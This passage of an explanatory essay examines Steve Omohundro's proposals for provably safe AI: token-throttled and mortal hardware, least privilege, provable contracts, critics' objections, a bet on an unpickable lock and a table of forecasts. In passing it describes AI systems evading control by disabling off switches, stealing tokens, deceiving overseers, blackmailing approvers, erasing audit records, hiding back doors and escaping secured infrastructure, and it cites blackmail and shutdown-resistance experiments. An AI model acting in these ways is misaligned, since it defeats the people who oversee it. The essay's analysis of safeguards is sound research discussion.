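Such a device would sign messages with a secret key, and other devices would act only on messages with a valid signature. Its sensors would monitor things like temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. If they detected tampering, the device would erase the key and could no longer prove its identity to other devices. In a laboratory, detecting tampering might also trigger the destruction of dangerous biological material. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that attackers could exploit this response to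 disable equipment. For example, shaking a hospital's pumps might be enough to stop them.

Mortal AI has an expiry date, after which the hardware will not run it. The hardware needs a secure clock, since an AI that controlled the clock could avoid expiring. Similarly, geofenced AI runs only in permitted places and needs a secure location sensor.

Throttled AI runs on chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue the tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If each token expired after an hour, the regulator could shut the project down within an hour by issuing no more.

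This would change the incentives of Omohundro's chess robot, which disabled its off switch to keep running. A throttled robot stops unless someone keeps issuing it tokens, so it gains nothing by disabling a switch. But it would have a reason to steal tokens or deceive the people who issue them. The same hardware could also limit copying. In a comment on LessWrong, Omohundro wrote that provable protection for AI hardware would allow "hard controls" on an AI's computing power and its ability to replicate.

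Under least privilege, an old principle of computer security, each user or program should have access only to what it needs for its legitimate purpose. The pump's AI needs the patient's chart and the dose log, but not the hospital's email. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model learned about the affair from emails, so cutting off its access would have removed the threat. But an assistant that manages someone's email has to read it, which makes "what it needs" hard to define. The "guarantee" is still a research question. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether the principle can be formally specified at all, and they list these hardware limits among their challenge problems. Protected chips from Apple and Intel already store keys securely, but they lack the proofs against every physical attack that the proposal requires.

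### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Omohundro co-authored, describes a family of approaches that combine a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. It names Tegmark and Omohundro's paper as a central example.

The pump has all three parts. The specification is the limit of 40 mg in 24 hours. The world model describes how turning the motor delivers the drug, so that a limit on the dose can be proved from facts about the motor. The verifier is the proof checker. Provable contracts make the specification and the verifier easy to see, but the world model is just as necessary, as with the elevator and its stuck door sensor.

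The wider framework calls for "high-assurance quantitative guarantees," which can be probabilistic. If the motor occasionally sticks, nobody can prove that an overdose is impossible, but they might be able to prove that the chance is below one in a million per year. Tegmark and Omohundro had already listed such proofs among their challenge problems, so the two approaches are more alike than the phrase "provably safe" suggests.

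### From liability law to rules built into machines

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro considers liability law slow and unpredictable but workable for current AI. Victims of a harmful product can sue its maker, which gives companies a reason to make products safe. He expects this to fail for AI that matches human thinking, because a court has to know who caused the harm, which could be hard to establish. People had downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify such a model on a home computer. A capable AI could also hack the systems that hold the evidence and erase the audit records, or make an attack appear to come from someone else.

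Omohundro's partial remedy is a provenance record for every AI model and everything it generates, showing who made it and how it has changed. A cloud provider could compute a hash of a model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and include it in a signed record. Social networks, email services and drone makers could then refuse models or content without a valid record. Some cameras already sign their pictures similarly. He accepts that nobody can police the whole internet like this, so he would check records at the points where AI affects people. Even there, a record only helps to assign blame after the harm, so he prefers provable contracts that prevent it.

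He also rejects the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop," with a person approving what the AI does. He argues that people are too slow to supervise a complex system and that an AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. He wants "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people decide the rules in advance and machines enforce them. This protects the person who would otherwise approve each action, but a clever AI could still try to influence whoever writes the rules.

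Those rules could also become very long. Omohundro would use autoformalization to translate existing manuals and textbooks into formal language, and he reports that the formal version is usually four to ten times as long as the original. A 300-page safety manual would become 1,200 to 3,000 pages. People are supposed to have to understand only the rules and the checker, but rules that long would be much harder to understand than the checker.

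On StarTalk, Omohundro proposed keeping AIs as tools without agency, but his 2025 essay is more flexible. He points out in the essay that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is an agent but is harmless because it can act only on a Go board. Provable contracts would confine more capable agents in a similar way.

He also told StarTalk that people will need AI to design the secure hardware. When Tyson compared this to asking a prisoner to design his own cell, Omohundro agreed, but said that an agent should not do the job because it would "find some way to hide a back door." This implies that a proof doesn't remove all need to trust the designer. The specification may have gaps, and a hostile designer would look for them.

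The Future of Life Institute episode also spends about two and a half minutes on "risks of totalitarianism." The design raises this risk because a government that controlled the tokens could switch off any AI it disliked, including those its opponents used. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that makes breaking the rules physically impossible, so people would be unable to break an unjust rule and defend themselves in court, as they can with a law.

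Tegmark and Omohundro's main safeguard is the provable meta-contract, which limits how people can create or change other contracts. It might require a vote before any change, or require every contract to respect certain basic human values. This could stop an official from quietly rewriting the rules, but someone still has to write the highest meta-contract and decide who votes. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

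## Objections to provable safety and the record of his forecasts

Omohundro's most detailed critics generally favor formal verification. They accept that it works for software but doubt he can extend it as far beyond software, or as soon, as he wants.

### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson made the longest case against Omohundro on LessWrong in August 2024. Dickson mainly argued that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in the landing software wouldn't make it fail, but their proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to programming. On those figures, perfect software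 would reduce the failure rate only from 50 percent to 40.

Safety proofs are much harder for living things. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need an accurate starting point. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

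Omohundro replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary experience, leaving aside places like black holes and energies above about 10¹¹ electron volts. He added that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything, and gave the example of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and is a distance x from its resting point, the spring pulls it back with a force kx, so its acceleration a satisfies ma = −kx. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its velocity. This changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero, so E stays constant. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With k = 100 newtons per metre and E = 2 joules, the weight stays within 20 cm of its resting point forever.

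The example of an ideal spring is a good answer to Dickson's claim that guarantees about physical systems would hold only for short periods. But the spring has a conserved quantity that makes the proof easy, and another commenter doubted that a brain or a large neural network has anything so simple. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict, but said we can still prove that they stay within limits.

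His appeal to fundamental physics is less convincing. Engineers work out the strength of a bridge using approximations rather than particle physics, and these hold well enough when nobody is trying to break them. Omohundro suggested writing bridge engineers' rules in Lean, so that anyone could check whether a design follows them. A commenter replied that he could easily follow the rules and still build a bridge that collapsed, because they were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Omohundro accepted that current practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary and called for a much higher standard. He is worried about hostile AI designers, so his proposal depends on that standard, and the hard work of developing it remains to be done.

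### Moving the problem somewhere else

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool called Hypothesis that about a million programmers use, turned down an invitation to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that once you have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit," because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

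Hatfield-Dodds took his example from Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. He said they were asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology."

Omohundro told Dickson that he had a much simpler scheme in mind, in which a synthesizer would make a sequence only if an approved body had signed it digitally. The proof would show that the machine can't run without a signature. This would be well worth having, because anyone can buy a synthesizer for a few thousand dollars and the smallpox genome is public. But it is a retreat from the goal in the 2023 paper, which was for AI to produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans." The approved body would decide what is safe, and no proof can show that its decisions are right.

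Hatfield-Dodds also thinks Omohundro's proposal on StarTalk to keep AIs as tools won't work. Anyone can ask a tool for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and ask again. A few lines of code that repeat these steps make the tool an agent.

Another critic pointed out that proving a program secure is very different from proving it harmless. For example, a program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of requests that all look innocent. A proof that this will never happen would need to describe the server, including the bug. Omohundro avoids this problem by securing the server instead, and he describes his aim as making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. But then every important server needs securing, and he says the transition "may involve great hardship and loss of life." An AI could also hide and build its own equipment outside the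 secured infrastructure. He called this "potentially huge" and said his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

### Wrong definitions

Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, worried about how safety would be defined, which he expected to be much harder than defining security. Cryptographers have been proving schemes secure for decades, and they still sometimes find that a proof was wrong or that its definition of "secure" left something out. Such omissions are easy to make. If a specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

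AI could make this worse if it writes both the specifications and the proofs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post by people who write formal code, warns that such code can be sloppy too.

Omohundro replies that every guarantee holds against a stated class of attackers. A front door might need to resist a burglar with hand tools, while the most secure infrastructure should resist anything that obeys the laws of physics. He told Dai that working out these classes is part of what people should be doing now. Stating the class makes the claims more honest, because users can see what a proof leaves out. But the classes are still hard to define, and Dai pointed out that cryptographers had needed decades to work out concepts that seemed much simpler.

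Both sides use the same example, an attack called Rowhammer. A program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, and the electrical disturbance changes the protected cell without anything writing to it. A proof that assumes ideal memory would wrongly rule this out. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no and uses Rowhammer to explain why. The page argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that the danger is so great that nobody needs to demand proof before deciding to stop.

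Soares helped build the mathematical model that supports Omohundro's drives, so the two agree on much of the danger. But Omohundro thinks Rowhammer shows why we need more formal methods. He would model the memory chip's electromagnetic behavior, find all the harmful access patterns, and have AI rewrite programs to avoid them. That might well fix Rowhammer, now that people know about it, but the website's point also applies to similar attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

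They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Omohundro signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and said a pause "would be great if it were possible," but he thinks any pause would be short and would want people to use it to build provable infrastructure.

He also said that critics had misunderstood him. His claim was that if a system really does guarantee a property, there is a proof of it, and that the proof is worth writing down "if it is practical," so that other people can check it. He wasn't claiming that formal methods could find the rules for any safety property someone might want. This is the most persuasive part of his reply, though by requiring that the proof be practical to write down, he concedes much of what the critics were saying.

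Some supporters of formal methods have distanced themselves from the stronger version of provable safety. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, gives "prove that the AI is correct" as an example of what its author does not say.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro listed 14 projects that could advance provable safety. The eighth was to design a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" by simulating locks and ways of picking them. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, because lockpickers exploit the way ordinary locks do both together.

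The lock is a good test because it is small, physical and easy to attack. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would try it or that any attempt would fail. He also offered to bet against another project on the list, a library of machine-learning methods with useful proven bounds on their behavior.

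Omohundro declined, saying he was "not into betting" and was claiming only that the projects should happen. But he added that he saw no huge barriers to them, which is a kind of prediction that Hatfield-Dodds was offering to test.

Another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking and has made at least three consistent copies of the lock.
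- If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds loses if credible attempts fail and wins if one succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were made, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance.

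Even these terms leave a gap of the kind Dai described. If a lock has only a thousand possible keys and each takes ten seconds to try, someone with a full set can open it in under three hours. A specification has to state whether that counts as picking. Another commenter asked about an electronic key that could probe the lock and adjust its own shape. The two sides left such questions to an arbiter from the LessWrong team.

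Taking the bet didn't require much optimism. Ignoring the charity outcome, someone who risks $1,000 to win $10,000 breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 percent. The taker later reported that their estimate had fallen below 10 percent, because they had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and none had, but they didn't concede, since they were unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work.

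Nobody appears to have announced a qualifying lock by early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win within weeks. This would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because apparently nobody has seriously tried to make one. It would be better evidence that good tools and a published list of projects aren't enough to get the physical work started.

### How the forecasts turned out

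Omohundro often passes on what researchers in the field expect, and it isn't always clear how confident he is himself. Six of his statements from 2024 are specific enough to check:

| Date | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AI proves theorems as well as people with PhDs | Mid-2026 | Correct |
| July 2024 | AI may write verified control software from a specification in an afternoon | Mid-2026 | Partly correct |
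| July 2024 | A model spreads that rewrites the world's software with proofs | From 2025 | Has not happened |
| December 2024 | AI reaches graduate-student level in mathematics | End of 2024 | Too early |
| December 2024 | AIs can act on the basic drives | End of 2026 | Partly correct |
| December 2024 | AI mathematicians help design hardware with proven properties | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Open |

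The last three come from a StarTalk episode released on 13 December 2024. Omohundro said that groups building AI mathematicians expected to match graduate students "by the end of this year," which almost certainly meant 2024. That was too soon, since AlphaProof, the best-known theorem prover of 2024, had only reached silver-medal standard, together with a companion program, at an olympiad for school students.

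The two-year forecast did much better. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes AI systems helping to solve several long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI has also translated modern Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean, filling in missing steps. A PhD student has to prove something new, and these systems help to prove things that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for years. The forecast came from "many researchers" rather than from Omohundro alone, but he built his strategy on it. His advice to prepare for future tools instead of spending a year building verified systems by hand was good.

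Omohundro told StarTalk that AIs able to act on the basic drives were probably a year or two away. Models have since resisted shutdown in experiments, although unclear instructions may explain much of that.

The hopeful scenario, in which people would adapt Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to produce verified software and hardware and "the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear," was the least accurate. Goldhaber and Omohundro presented it as a possibility, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction, but it shows what they thought could happen quickly once AI was good at proofs. One commenter at the time thought the whole program would need at least a 5-to-10-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of the work, but agreed that how people would respond was "the great unknown." He suspected that the big changes would come only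 after AI had caused disasters.

### What AI has verified so far

The closest thing to that scenario came in October 2026, from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Some of the libraries needed patches before the proofs would work. By comparison, verifying seL4 took 20 person-years of human work.

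The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. This testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers them all. Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A proof checker can verify them even though they are too long for anyone to read, which is what Omohundro meant by using the work of an AI without having to trust it.

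The guarantees are narrow, though. A typical one shows that a test program built from the library and running on a RISC-V processor can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library gives the right answer. A drug pump could have this guarantee and still deliver ten times the correct dose. The test programs are also single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. The race condition that Omohundro's colleagues missed for six months involved a parallel program, so a proof like this wouldn't have caught it.

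These limits fit Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proving theorems and that the real difficulty would be modelling the world and writing specifications. *How to solve secure program synthesis*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar gap in software, where AI can now write programs from a prompt and is getting good at proofs, but producing secure programs is still an open problem. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), Alperen Keles writes that AI has made formal verification mainstream. But hearing that a system has been verified doesn't make him much more confident in it, because people mean such different things by "verified".

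Progress on proofs about physical systems has been slower. One of the best examples long predates the current AI tools. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision and that the US aviation regulator has since adopted. They proved that its advice was safe in part of the problem, assuming that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The proof provides a real guarantee about moving aircraft, but it does not cover an adversary who tampers with the controls.

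No system in use is publicly known to implement Omohundro's full design, in which secure hardware blocks a powerful AI from acting without a valid proof. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), prepared for a meeting that August, says only that formal methods "can potentially provide guaranteed boundaries on AI systems" in critical infrastructure. The participants' task was to identify the challenges, collect success stories and decide who should do what next.
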